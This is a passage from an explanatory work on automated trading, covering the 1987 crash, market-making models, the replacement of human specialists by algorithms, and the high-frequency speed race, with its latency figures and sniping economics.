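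At 12:15 the CME suspended trading in futures. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures trading resumed. The Task Force argued that the halt had helped by stopping insurers who could sell only futures and by hiding the alarming discount. The CME's own committee of inquiry credited Tuesday's recovery to the Federal Reserve and to companies that announced share buybacks. The drop in stocks after futures reopened fits the Task Force's explanation better, but one halt of under an hour, on a day full of other news, is weak evidence.

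### The printers and the dealers

On Monday firms entered orders for 396 million shares into DOT. Orders reached the floor faster than the printers at some specialists' posts could print them. A customer selling at the market price might get a very different price from the one on the screen when the order was entered. A limit order could arrive after the market had moved past its price. The bottleneck was where the automated system passed orders to people, and better printers would only have moved it to the specialists.

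The systems that completed small trades automatically on Nasdaq often shut down. SOES and similar systems run by large brokers had a safety feature that stopped trading in a stock if the best offer to sell was no higher than the best bid to buy. Such quotes usually mean that somebody's price is out of date, and market makers could lose a great deal of money if a machine kept trading on them. These quotes became common in the confusion. Among the 50 largest Nasdaq stocks, automatic trading in a stock was stopped for an average of 43 percent of the time on Monday and 53 percent on Tuesday.

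Some orders piled up during these stoppages and went through in batches when the systems restarted. Market makers who left SOES had to honor their quoted price for only 100 shares instead of 1,000. Eighteen of the 50 largest firms took no part in SOES on Tuesday, up from four on Monday. Prices paid for the same Nasdaq stock at practically the same moment sometimes differed by more than 20 percent.

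The human dealers' behavior varied. NYSE specialists bought $486 million of stock on Monday, much of it in the first hour and a half, when buying was most likely to cost them money. But in a sample of 50 large stocks, 30 percent of specialists sold more than they bought that day, and 82 percent did on Tuesday. In 31 stocks that the Task Force also examined in detail, specialists generally traded against the market's direction in 18 and with it in eight on Monday. On Tuesday, they traded against it in 12 and with it in 12.

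On Monday, the independent traders known as locals, who acted as market makers in Chicago's futures pit, bought only $221 million more than they sold. They had no duty to steady prices, and by mid-afternoon they had stopped countering the fall.

All the specialists together could have bought at most about $3 billion of stock on Monday morning. The Task Force estimated that portfolio insurers' formulas called for sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over the few days of the crash. The specialists could not have absorbed sales of that size, even with faster machines or more willingness to buy.

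### How much of the fall did insurers cause?

News explains part of the first week's decline. Fortune used a standard formula in which higher interest rates lower the price investors will pay for a given stream of profits. Stocks were then selling at about 20 times a year's earnings, and the long-term interest rate rose by 0.32 percentage points between Tuesday and Friday. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 6.4 percent, while the actual fall was about 10 percent. He concluded that nothing in the news could account for the size of Monday's fall. Company executives apparently agreed, since they bought unusually large amounts of their own firms' shares that October.

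The Task Force blamed portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds for selling with little regard to price, and other traders for selling ahead of them. The SEC's staff were more cautious. According to Lindsey and Pecora's *10 Years After*, the staff's 1988 study found that futures and the strategies that used them were not the only cause of the fall, but were a significant factor in speeding it up and deepening it.

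The CME had appointed its committee to examine the part its own futures had played. Miller, Hawke and colleagues (1988), in *Final Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, argued that the selling had reached New York and Chicago at the same time, and that futures only seemed to fall first because so many stocks had opened late. This explains Monday morning well, but not the afternoon. Fortune notes that 57 stocks in the S&P 500 opened late and that all except six were trading by noon. After that, correcting the index for stale prices made little difference, and futures stayed well below the index.

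The committee also thought critics had exaggerated the insurers' share of the selling. It estimated that insurers' futures sales on Monday were equivalent to 20 to 30 percent of all sales on the NYSE, so other investors had sold three to five times as much. The Task Force put the insurers' share of futures sales, excluding those by locals, at more than 40 percent. These figures are compatible because they compare the insurers' sales with different totals. Neither measures how far the insurers moved prices, which depends on how eager others were to buy.

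A statistical test by the CME's staff found no reliable link between price changes over 15-minute periods and trading by pension funds or brokers in the same periods. Miller and colleagues accepted that fear of insurance selling may have done at least as much damage as the selling itself. The test could easily miss that effect, because prices can fall at one o'clock if traders expect an insurer to sell at two.

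Fortune describes another test of the cascade theory, a study by the economist Santoni of minute-by-minute prices on October 19. Changes in futures prices tended to come before changes in stock prices, as the theory predicts. But changes in stock prices did not lead to later changes in futures prices, which the theory's feedback loop also requires. Stock trades were reported very late that day, which may have scrambled the order of events in the data, so the result is evidence against the theory but not conclusive.

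The two inquiries did agree that the stock and futures markets were most chaotic when arbitrage no longer linked them. Arbitrage had carried selling into the stock market, but it had also brought buyers to the futures market. When it stopped, the two markets fell separately.

Data from other countries provide a harder test of the Task Force's explanation. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 stock markets and found that 19 fell by more than 20 percent that month. The American fall was the fifth smallest in local currency and the eleventh smallest in a common currency. Countries with computer-directed trading tended to have smaller falls when Roll considered that factor alone. When he considered several factors together, by far the best predictor of a country's fall was how strongly its market had usually responded to movements in world stock prices.

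This makes it hard to blame the worldwide crash on computer-directed trading, which many of the countries lacked, but it is weaker evidence about what started the crash. Computer-directed trading is a much broader category than portfolio insurance, and comparing 23 countries cannot show whether selling in one of them set off the declines in the others. Asian markets outside Japan were the first to fall sharply on October 19, but by then the Dow had dropped about 10 percent in three days. Roll's explanation also leaves open why the world market moved at all, as Fortune points out.

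The Task Force's figures imply that American stocks were worth about $3.75 trillion before the crash, so insured funds held only around 2 percent of them. Even people who blame the insurers have to explain how such a small share could have moved prices so far. Leland himself offered one explanation with Gennotte in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990). In their model, a lower price normally attracts buyers, but investors may also take a falling price as a sign that somebody else has bad news. If they don't know that a formula is behind the sales, they become less willing to buy just as the formula requires more selling. Prices can then suddenly drop a long way, even with relatively few insured funds.

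Jacobs reports that in their model, insured funds holding 5 percent of the market can cause a 30 percent fall if nobody knows about the funds' plans, but only a 1 percent fall if everyone does. Insured funds held a smaller share in 1987, so the 30 percent figure is not an estimate for the actual crash. The model does suggest a remedy that its supporters called "sunshine trading," in which insurers would announce their sales in advance so that buyers could prepare.

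Portfolio insurers' selling plans were partly known in October 1987, and traders who had worked them out sold first. Critics of sunshine trading expected that announcing trades in advance would encourage more selling ahead of insurers. Gennotte and Leland's result depends on buyers also learning about the sales and having the money and time to act.

Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer (1992), in *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987*, place the original mistake earlier. Insured funds buy as prices rise, and in their model other investors mistake those purchases for a sign of good news. Prices climb too high, then drop when investors discover how much of the buying followed a formula. Miller and colleagues doubted that insurance had raised prices much. They calculated that it might have moved at most $30 billion into stocks, less than 5 percent of the market's $600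 billion rise between January and August. That comparison assumes a dollar of buying adds about a dollar to the market's value, but it can add more if investors misread the purchases as good news.

Later work has given the Task Force some support. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) compared five crashes with a general model of how far heavy selling moves prices, and found that prices fell about as much in the 1987 crash as the model predicted.

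None of this shows that the computers were essential. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions as Factors*, argued that portfolio insurance mostly formalized an old habit of selling to cut losses, which can be done without a computer. In a survey he made just after the crash, 5.5 percent of institutional investors said they used portfolio insurance, while 10.2 percent of institutions and about 10 percent of wealthy individuals had some policy of selling to limit losses. About half the institutions and a third of the individuals recalled thinking or talking about the crash of 1929 in the days before October 19. People questioned after a crash may overstate how much they had worried beforehand, but the survey makes it plausible that many insured funds would have sold anyway.

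If Shiller is right, the formulas mattered mainly because they committed a few very large funds to selling in the same way at the same time. Speed had little to do with why those funds adopted them, since a manager could have worked out the target holding by hand and traded less often. Sellers of portfolio insurance offered protection that funds could not readily buy elsewhere. The crash made that protection less attractive, and by the spring of 1988 many funds had given up portfolio insurance. According to Miller and colleagues, the remaining programs gave managers more freedom to depart from the formula when futures looked too cheap to sell. The Task Force recommended circuit breakers to halt trading in future emergencies.

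## Market making by machine

When stocks crashed in 1987, people still set most of the prices at which American market makers would buy and sell. Programs took over most of that work over the next twenty years. A quote consists only of a bid, an offer and the number of shares to trade at each, but it is hard to revise those numbers in time, and anyone can trade against an outdated quote.

### Trading with someone who knows more

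A market maker usually can't tell why a customer is selling. A pension fund may need cash, or it may have learned something that will soon lower the price. The market maker quotes the same price in either case, so the spread has to bring in enough from ordinary trades to cover the losses on trades with better-informed customers.

Suppose a dealer buys at a distance h below the mid-price, which is halfway between the market's best bid and offer, and sells at h above it. The distance h is the half-spread. On most trades the price stays put and the dealer earns h a share. But in a proportion p of trades, the price jumps by J against the dealer immediately afterwards, and the dealer makes h − J, which is normally a loss. The average profit per share is

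(1 − p) × h + p × (h − J) = h − p × J

so the dealer breaks even when h = p × J.

In the invented order book for the manufacturer's stock, the spread was 25 cents, so the half-spread h was 12.5 cents. If jumps are 50 cents, a dealer quoting that spread breaks even when a quarter of all trades come just before a bad jump. If only a tenth do, a half-spread of 5 cents is enough to break even, and competition could narrow the spread to 10 cents.

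Now suppose the dealer gets faster and cancels quotes in time to avoid five of those ten bad trades. Of the 95 trades that remain, five are bad, so p falls to 5.3 percent and the break-even spread falls from 10 cents to 5.3. If the better-informed traders get faster instead and add five bad trades, 15 of 105 are bad and the break-even spread rises to 14.3 cents. The effect of speed on the spread depends on how fast dealers are compared with the people looking for stale quotes.

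A dealer who stays slow while others speed up is even worse off. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, point out that traders who are better at avoiding bad trades can leave those trades to everyone else, and may even drive their rivals out. Dealers therefore had a reason to automate even where people could cope with the number of orders.

### Holding too much stock

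A dealer also risks a fall in the price of whatever stock is on hand, even if no customer knows more than the dealer does. Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, gave a formula for adjusting quotes to this inventory. It starts from a "reservation price", which is roughly what a share is worth to this particular dealer:

r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

Here, s is the mid-price and q is the number of shares the dealer holds, which is negative if the dealer has sold borrowed shares. γ measures how strongly the dealer dislikes risk, and σ is volatility, the typical size of the price's random movements. T is the time when the dealer adds up the results, such as the market close, and t is the current time.

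In the paper's example, s is $100, σ is $2 over a session and γ is 0.1. At the start of the session, T − t is 1, so each share held lowers the reservation price by 0.1 × 2² × 1 = $0.40. A dealer holding two shares therefore has a reservation price of $99.20.

The discount comes from a deduction for risk. In the model, holding q shares to the end is worth qs − ½γq²σ²(T − t) to the dealer. Because q is squared, each extra share adds more risk than the last. Two shares are worth $199.20 and three are worth $298.20, so a dealer holding two would pay at most $99.00 for a third. One share is worth $99.80, so the dealer would sell one of the two for no less than $99.40. The reservation price is halfway between $99.00 and $99.40.

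The dealer then centers the quotes on r instead of s. The best spread is γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k), where k measures how quickly customer orders drop off as a quote moves away from the mid-price. With k at 1.5, the spread at the start of the session is $1.69.

| Shares held | Reservation price | Bid | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | $100.80 | $99.95 | $101.65 |
| 0 | $100.00 | $99.15 | $100.85 |
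| 2 | $99.20 | $98.35 | $100.05 |

When the dealer holds two shares, it asks 5 cents above the mid-price and bids $1.65 below it. A customer is then about eleven times as likely to buy from the dealer as to sell to it, so the inventory tends to shrink. In 1,000 simulated sessions, a dealer following this strategy made $65.0 on average, with a standard deviation of $6.6. A dealer who kept the same average spread but always centered it on the mid-price made $68.4, with a standard deviation of $12.7. Adjusting quotes to inventory therefore reduced the average profit by about 5 percent and the standard deviation by almost half.

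*Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still treats the model as a reference for newer methods. But the formula leaves out better-informed customers, and *Market Making under a Weakly Consistent Limit Order Book Model* (2019) notes that it also ignores fees, order sizes, the queue at each price and the minimum price step. The price step mattered a lot in practice, because a dealer who has to quote in eighths of a dollar can't lower a bid by 5 cents.

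### Programs without a market to trade on

Human dealers adjusted their prices for inventory without the formula. Avellaneda and Stoikov cite a 1984 study which found that inventory significantly affected options dealers' prices at the American Stock Exchange. A program had the advantage of making the adjustment for hundreds of securities at once.

Thomas Peterffy, a programmer, became an options market maker on that exchange in 1977. Each stock had about 20 listed options, and the specialist was supposed to remember which of five traders had bid for which option, and in what order. Peterffy (2022) called this "a physically impossible task for a human". In 1983, his firm, Timber Hill, brought handheld computers onto the trading floor to price options. According to Interactive Brokers, the brokerage he later built, members of the Chicago options exchange quickly banned the devices to protect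 their own profits.

By 1986 Timber Hill had a system that generated bids and offers for every listed option without human help, but it still needed people to carry those prices to the trading floors and get others to accept them. The first electronic options exchange in the United States opened in 2000. Timber Hill soon handled half the volume there with two people watching in the office, while on the other American exchanges it employed more than 200 floor members to handle 10 to 15 percent of national volume.

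Peterffy says the large market-making firms effectively controlled the exchanges' boards and did not want to move to electronic trading. His account is partisan, since he had lobbied for electronic exchanges. But neither speed nor low stakes can easily explain why fourteen years passed between a working program and an American exchange on which it could trade by itself.

Automated Trading Desk (ATD), founded in South Carolina in 1989, ran into similar trouble with stocks. Its founders, finance professor David Whitcomb and a former student of his, had once built an equation to predict horse races. Whitcomb designed a similar one to estimate a stock's price 30 seconds ahead. *A Material Political Economy* (MacKenzie, 2016), a history based partly on interviews with people from the firm, reports that the equation's most useful input was the price of S&P 500 futures in Chicago, which usually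 moved slightly before the stocks did.

In a test on the NYSE in 1990, the program made 1.9 cents a share before costs, but ATD had to pay a member firm 3 cents a share in commission. The program also had to wait for specialists, who could set their terminals so that no order traded until they pressed "enter". ATD survived because an investment bank agreed to charge it only the estimated cost of trading, in return for most of the profit.

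Nasdaq was an easier target. In the mid-1990s ATD automated the methods of the SOES bandits, day traders who profited from dealers' out-of-date quotes. A rule of the dealers' association barred market makers from using a program to adjust their quotes in line with other dealers'. A former association employee told MacKenzie that the rule was meant to stop dealers from automatically backing away from trades. Dealers therefore had to make these adjustments by hand while ATD's machines traded against their out-of-date quotes, which raised p for the dealers.

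The day traders also needed somewhere to sell what they had bought, and in the mid-1990s a firm that served them launched Island, an electronic network. Any user could post bids and offers on Island and cancel them quickly, and a computer could reconstruct the whole order book from its data feed. Trades took less than 10 milliseconds, according to a Cato Institute review of MacKenzie's later book. By early 1999 Island claimed to trade 95 million shares a day, about 10 percent of Nasdaq's volume. *May Day II* (Lux and Willoughby, 1999) reported that it had 19 employees, none of whom traded.

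ATD became one of Island's heaviest users. It acted as a market maker without the official title or its duties. In early 2001 it traded about 55 million shares a day, at an average profit of almost 0.9 cents per share.

One of ATD's most expensive mistakes was later made in inventory control. A young programmer updating an algorithm swapped a plus sign and a minus sign, so the program responded to a growing position by doubling it, over and over. He pressed the stop button after 52 seconds, by which time ATD had lost $3 million. To make its systems faster, the firm had removed controls that would have caught the error.

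### Spreads of one cent

The break-even formula gives the least a dealer can charge, but for years customers paid much more. Until 1997, American stocks traded in steps of an eighth of a dollar (12.5 cents), so spreads could not be narrower than that. On Nasdaq, dealers kept spreads at about 25 cents by avoiding prices in odd eighths, such as $20⅛, and those who posted such prices risked abusive phone calls from competitors.

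The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz drew attention to the missing prices in 1994. Dealers eventually paid $910 million to settle private lawsuits. After the SEC's order handling rules took effect in 1997, spreads on many Nasdaq stocks fell by 30 percent within weeks, according to Lux and Willoughby. Most of that early improvement probably came from forcing dealers to show customers' better prices rather than from faster quoting.

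The minimum price step fell to a sixteenth of a dollar in 1997 and to one cent by April 2001. Whitcomb had urged Congress to make the change and expected spreads to settle at 2.5 or 3 cents. For most heavily traded stocks, they fell to one cent almost immediately. A market maker who bought and sold 1,000 shares made $62.50 at a spread of one-sixteenth and $10 at one cent, before any losses to better-informed traders.

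MacKenzie concludes that human market making was no longer profitable. If so, cost was as important as speed. A person might still have kept up with a quiet stock, but could not have made a profit at a sixth of the old revenue per trade. The change also hurt ATD, as did competition from newer firms with faster systems, and ATD lost $16 million in 2003.

Until 2003, clerks at the NYSE specialists' posts typed in most changes to the best bid and offer. Hendershott and colleagues write that the clerks typed continuously from open to close and were barely keeping up. That year the exchange introduced "autoquote", which published a new quote whenever the best price in the electronic order book changed. The clerks' difficulty keeping up is unusually direct evidence that workload led the exchange to automate this task. Specialists continued to execute most trades manually after the change.

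That ended in 2006, when the NYSE switched to automatic execution under what it called the Hybrid Market. Specialists could quote through their own algorithms, and the exchange gave them an advance look at each incoming order.

### The end of the specialist

In October 2008 the SEC approved a plan to replace the NYSE's specialists with "designated market makers" over about ten weeks. The SEC received no comment letters on the plan, according to its *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2008).

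The new market makers still had a duty to trade with their own money when supply and demand were temporarily out of balance. Unlike the specialists, they did not have to stay out of trades that did not need a dealer or let customers' orders go first at the same price. In exchange, they gave up the advance look at incoming orders.

Designated market makers also had to have either a bid or an offer at the best price in the country for at least 10 percent of the trading day, or 5 percent (about 20 minutes) in stocks that traded a million or more shares a day. The exchange averaged the time over a month, so a firm could meet the target while staying away for the worst hour of the month. The general duty to keep the market orderly still applied during that hour, but only "in so far as reasonably practicable".

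The larger change was that fewer trades involved anyone with such a duty. High-frequency firms that made markets without an official role could stop at any time, and by late 2009 most trading in NYSE-listed stocks took place outside the NYSE.

Specialists had fulfilled the old duty unevenly. In 1987, some bought heavily as prices fell, while others sold. Most trades did not depend on them either. From 2001 to 2005, specialists took part in about 12 percent of trading in the largest companies and 15 percent in the smallest, among the stocks that Hendershott and colleagues studied.

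Specialists were also well paid for accepting the duty. Until the 2000s they closely guarded access to their order books, and they could delay a trade until it suited them. At the end of the 1990s, a specialist firm's operating margin could exceed 50 percent. Goldman Sachs paid $6.5 billion for one such firm in 2000 and sold its NYSE business for $30 million in 2014. The two deals may not have covered exactly the same business, but the drop in price suggests that the privileges were worth far more than the duty cost. Once competition and electronic trading eroded those privileges, the exchange had much less to offer in return for a promise to buy in a falling market.

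People stayed involved in openings, closings, large block trades and certain sharp imbalances, when the NYSE believed human interaction was essential. Under the stakes-first rule, they would have kept roughly the same jobs.

### Who paid less to trade

Spreads narrowed as algorithmic trading grew, but new rules and decimal prices took effect in the same years. To separate the causes, Hendershott and colleagues used the NYSE's staggered introduction of autoquote. The exchange switched it on for six large stocks on January 29, 2003, for more than 200 others over the next two months, and for the rest on May 27. Until then, stocks without autoquote served as a comparison for stocks that had it, since general market news affected both groups.

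The study followed 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003. The economists could not see which orders came from programs, so they measured electronic messages relative to the value of trading. In the most active fifth of stocks, messages increased by about 50 percent as autoquote arrived, far more than people were likely to have added by hand.

For the largest fifth of companies, autoquote narrowed the quoted half-spread by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The effective half-spread, the difference between the mid-price and the price a customer got, fell by 0.17 basis points. At the group's average share price of $45.90, that would have saved a pension fund about $16 on a sale of 20,000 shares. This was the effect of one improvement to one exchange's quotes, so it is a poor measure of the total benefit of automation.

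Hendershott and colleagues also split the effective half-spread into two parts. One is how far the mid-price moved against the dealer in the five minutes after a trade, which roughly corresponds to p × J. The rest is the dealer's revenue. The table gives their estimates of what happened when algorithmic trading increased by one unit, meaning $100 less trading per electronic message.

| Change, in basis points | Largest fifth of companies | Next fifth |
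|---|---|---|
| Dealers' losses to later price moves | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| Dealers' revenue after those losses | +0.35 | +0.76 |
| Customers' cost (effective half-spread) | −0.18 | −0.32 |

Customers received only about a third of what dealers saved by avoiding bad trades. The economists had expected competition to reduce dealers' revenue. They suggest that few firms had good algorithms in 2003 and that rivals needed time to build their own.

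The study found no reliable effect on the spreads of smaller companies. Most of them got autoquote on the last day, which left little to compare. The period was also fairly calm, with rising prices, and the authors warned that firms might turn off their machines if prices fell sharply.

Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, found that the next step in automation, the Hybrid Market, widened spreads instead, because dealers lost more to better-informed traders. Prices did become less noisy. Based on the break-even formula, the effects on spreads may have differed because Autoquote gave dealers and their programs fresher information for their quotes, whereas the Hybrid Market let others trade against stale quotes sooner.

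Neither result shows whether investors who trade in large amounts gained. *High frequency trading and the execution costs of institutional investors* points out that spreads can improve across the market without making institutions better off. The spread is the cost of an order small enough to trade at the best price. Autoquote narrowed spreads but also reduced the number of shares available at that price. Hendershott and colleagues calculated that somewhat larger orders still cost less to trade, because quoted spreads fell by 10 percent and the quantity by only about 4 percent. But the average quote for the largest companies covered about 2,000 shares, worth $92,000, and the pension fund wants to sell ten times as many.

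A half-spread that is one cent narrower saves the fund $200 on its 20,000 shares. If market makers' programs detect a run of sales and lower their bids, so that the fund gets an average of two cents less per share, it loses $400. Hendershott and colleagues suspect that some programs look for this kind of pattern. A program that finds it protects its owner from a bad trade at the fund's expense.

Large investors disagreed about the earlier changes on Nasdaq too. A Vanguard manager estimated that narrower spreads saved the firm's funds $100,000 to $200,000 on every $100 million of trades, according to Lux and Willoughby. Traders at other fund companies complained that fast, small orders were jumping ahead of theirs.

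Small investors are much better customers for a market maker, because they rarely know anything the rest of the market doesn't. If one in 100 of their trades comes just before a 50-cent jump, the break-even half-spread is only half a cent. Some market makers therefore pay retail brokers for their customers' orders, and fill many of those orders without sending them to an exchange. ATD moved into this business when its high-frequency profits declined. Speed mattered less there, because the firm had up to a second to respond. Citigroup bought ATD for $680 million in 2007, mainly for this business.

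Peterffy refused to let his firm trade against its own brokerage customers. He recalled that almost all the direct customer orders disappeared as competitors bought up retail orders, and market making on the exchanges became unprofitable. His company stopped making markets and kept the brokerage.

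## The race for speed and the end of trade-by-trade supervision

In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers still changed their quotes largely by hand, which left them exposed to the day traders known as SOES bandits.

### Picking off the dealers

GAO's *The Effects of SOES on the Nasdaq Market* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes a typical trade. After good news, most dealers in a stock raise their bids from $19.75 to $20.25 and their offers from $20.00 to $20.50. One dealer isn't watching and still offers 1,000 shares at $20.00. A day trader's software flags the outdated quote, and the trader buys the shares through SOES, where the dealer can't refuse the order. The trader then sells them at $20.25 and makes $250 before costs.

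Harris and Schultz (1998), in *The trading profits of SOES bandits*, found that the day traders made money even though they had less information than the dealers. Their average profit per trade was small, but they traded dozens or hundreds of times a week. According to American Banker's *SOES Bandits Hurt Market for Small-Bank Stock*, a dealer might have 250 stocks to price and could not follow them all continuously.

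By September 1995, day traders accounted for about 83 percent of the shares traded through SOES. One firm, Datek, made about 12 million SOES trades between 1995 and March 1998, more than 30 percent of the total, according to the SEC (2003). Its traders used software called Watcher to react quickly. The SEC alleged that Datek secretly traded for itself on a system reserved for small customers, and the defendants agreed to pay $70 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

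Dealers complained that the day traders forced them to widen their spreads, and the day traders replied that they made dealers keep prices up to date. Foucault, Röell and Sandås (1999) modeled the dispute in *Imperfect Market-Monitoring and SOES Trading*. In their model, following the news takes effort, but a dealer can copy other dealers' quotes with little effort. Automatic execution makes copying riskier, because a speculator can trade with the copier before the copier updates its quotes. Dealers therefore follow the news more closely and compete harder on price. The paper also examined Nasdaq stocks and did not find wider spreads where SOES trading was heavier. This counts against the dealers' complaint, although the model had also predicted wider spreads.

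The dealers' association twice tried to replace SOES with a system that lacked automatic execution, and failed both times. Meanwhile, dealers automated the monitoring of their quotes, and stale prices became rarer. Dealers told GAO that at first they had been unable to adequately monitor all their stocks. They had an interest in exaggerating this difficulty, but the day traders' profits support their account. In this case, speed and workload clearly pushed dealers to automate.

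### From a price change to an order

Latency is mainly the time it takes for the exchange's data feed to report a change, the trader's computer to choose a response, the network to carry the order, and the exchange to reach that order in its queue. Traders now measure these delays in microseconds (millionths of a second) and nanoseconds (billionths).

Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, studied the time between successive events in the order books of four large American stocks from late 2023 to late 2025. Gaps of about 29 microseconds were especially common. They interpret this as the time it takes for news of a change to reach a computer in the exchange's data center and for an order to come back. The computer takes only a few of those microseconds to decide. About a quarter of events followed the previous one too quickly to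 be a reaction to it. Some of these probably came from several traders responding to the same signal, and others were coincidences.

Some traders receive the data sooner than others. Traders who buy an exchange's direct feed see a new quote within tens of microseconds. In 2015 and 2016, those who relied on the consolidated feed, which combines quotes from all American exchanges, waited about 1,128 microseconds, according to *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026). The consolidated feed has since become faster.

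Market data feeds also slow down when trading is busiest. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, analyzed more than a year of data on one stock index future at the CME. The exchange sends at most one packet about every 7.5 microseconds, and the delay before sending grows about tenfold when trades and orders come in bursts.

Computation is now often the shortest part. STAC, which benchmarks trading technology, tested a specialized chip that began sending an order 13.9 nanoseconds after receiving the last piece of data it needed. The test measured only the handling of incoming and outgoing messages, so a real strategy would take longer. Maciejewski's trading software updates its copy of the order book in about one microsecond. A small neural network can respond in less than two microseconds at least 99 percent of the time, according to audited results from April 2026 cited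 in a comment on NVIDIA's *Achieving Single-Digit Microsecond Latency Inference for Capital Markets*.

Network delay depends mostly on distance. Light takes about four milliseconds to travel between Chicago, where index futures trade, and the stock exchanges' computers in New Jersey. One company built a $300 million cable to cut three milliseconds from the round trip between Chicago and New York. Inside a data center, a few centimeters can matter. Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, keeps its customers' cables within 35 centimeters of the same length, which limits the difference in travel time to 1.75 nanoseconds.

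Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) shows how close the race has become. On its futures and options exchange, the fastest response time the equipment allows is 2,787 nanoseconds, measured from when the market data goes out to when the order comes in. In the most active products, about ten firms respond within 2,830 nanoseconds.

Some firms begin sending an order when the first bit of a market data message arrives, before they have received the price and quantity. If the rest of the message gives them no reason to trade, they change the order's destination while it is still going out. These speculative messages loaded one exchange's system so heavily that in 2020 it set up an address where firms could send the ones they no longer wanted.

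The last delay is the queue at the exchange. The matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers, handles orders for a given stock one at a time. In a burst, Deutsche Börse's system can take in about 8,000 messages per millisecond but start matching only about 300. A market maker's request to cancel a quote may therefore wait behind orders to trade against that quote.

| Event | Approximate time in microseconds |
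|---|---|
| Test chip starts an order after receiving the data | 0.014 |
| Trading software updates its order book | 1 |
| Fastest possible response at Deutsche Börse | 2.8 |
| Typical round trip in American stocks | 29 |
| Light travels from Chicago to New Jersey | 4,000 |
| A person sees a signal and presses a button | 200,000 or more |

A computer could complete almost 7,000 of the 29-microsecond round trips in the time a person takes to press one button, even when the person has no decision to make.

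### Sniping a stale quote

Speed matters most when a price changes in one market and a related quote elsewhere is briefly wrong. Suppose a market maker in New Jersey offers 1,000 shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 at $400.00 each. The S&P 500 future then jumps in Chicago, making each share of the fund worth $400.05. The market maker sends a cancellation, and other firms send orders to buy at the old price. If a buy order arrives first, its sender makes $50 at the market maker's expense, a practice traders call sniping.

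Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame exchanges' practice of processing orders one at a time. Even if ten equally fast firms learn of the change at the same instant, the exchange has to put one message first. If one firm owns the quote and the other nine try to snipe it, the owner's cancellation is processed first only a tenth of the time. Dealers widen their spreads to cover losses from sniping, so investors pay more to trade even when no trader has private information.

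The economists tested this with detailed exchange data on the S&P 500 future and the largest fund tracking the index. They looked for moments when a trader could profit by buying one and selling the other. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011. But competition had not made the opportunities smaller or rarer. Firms had to react faster to earn roughly the same profits, which the economists estimated at about $75 million a year for this one pair.

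Price gaps alone don't show how many traders tried to exploit them. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used about 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange to find out, covering 350 large British stocks over 43 trading days in 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, these messages include orders that arrived too late to trade and cancellations that arrived after the quote had been taken. The study counted a race when at least two traders acted on the same stock, price and side at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

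| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in an average FTSE 100 stock | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume in races | 22 percent |
| Average prize | About £2 |
| Share of races won by the top six firms | 82 percent |

In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange meant it was processed first. About a fifth of races were unprofitable for the winner, measured against the market price one second later.

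Only £2 is at stake in each race, so the stakes-first rule would also leave these decisions to a machine. Total profits from races were much larger, at about 0.5 basis points of the value of trading outside races. On a pension fund's sale of 20,000 shares at $40.00, that would be about $42. The average cost of trading, measured by the effective spread, was just over 3 basis points, so removing the races could lower that cost by about 17 percent.

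Extrapolating to the world's stock markets gives a cost of about $5 billion a year, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. That is a lot to infer from nine weeks of data on one exchange. The 17 percent figure also assumes that market makers would pass on all their savings, which NYSE dealers did not do in 2003. Aquilina and colleagues think the cost is too small for ordinary households to worry about, though significant for large investors.

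### Why a firm can't slow down alone

If the race is wasteful, firms might slow down and have somebody check their orders. Suppose two firms, A and B, each earn $6,000 a day from ordinary customers. Their gains and losses from sniping each other cancel out if they are equally fast, but if one is faster, it takes $4,000 a day from the other. Being fast costs $2,000 a day, while a slow firm saves that money and has a person review each order.

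| | B is slow | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is slow | A earns $6,000, B earns $6,000 | A earns $2,000, B earns $8,000 |
| A is fast | A earns $8,000, B earns $2,000 | A earns $4,000, B earns $4,000 |

Each firm earns $2,000 more by being fast, whatever the other does. Both therefore pay for speed and earn $4,000 each, although they would each earn $6,000 if both were slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of trading research, describes the speed race the same way and adds that investors end up paying for it through the spread.

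Even if every firm agreed to slow down, checking each order would be a huge job. At the rate in the London data, the FTSE 100 stocks had almost 54,000 races a day. A person who spent five seconds on each would need about 75 hours to review one day's worth, and races are only part of trading.

The argument applies mainly to firms that make their money in races. A pension fund deciding whether to sell a stock still has time to think. Some slower firms survive as market makers. In the London data, traders outside the top six supplied 58 percent of the shares that winners took in races. Aquilina and colleagues show that, in theory, a slow market maker can break even at the same spread as a fast one, although it loses every race for its own quotes. The fast market maker loses fewer of these races, but each time it quotes, it gives up the chance to snipe another firm's quotes.

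The result also depends on how much a firm earns by being faster. If that were only $1,000 a day in the example, neither firm would spend $2,000 on speed.

### Parameters, limits and the off switch

People who run fast trading programs mostly supervise the rules that produce the trades. With Avellaneda and Stoikov's formula, for example, a person can set the firm's risk aversion and let the program calculate each quote. People also decide which stocks a program may trade, how much it may hold or lose, and how many orders it may send.

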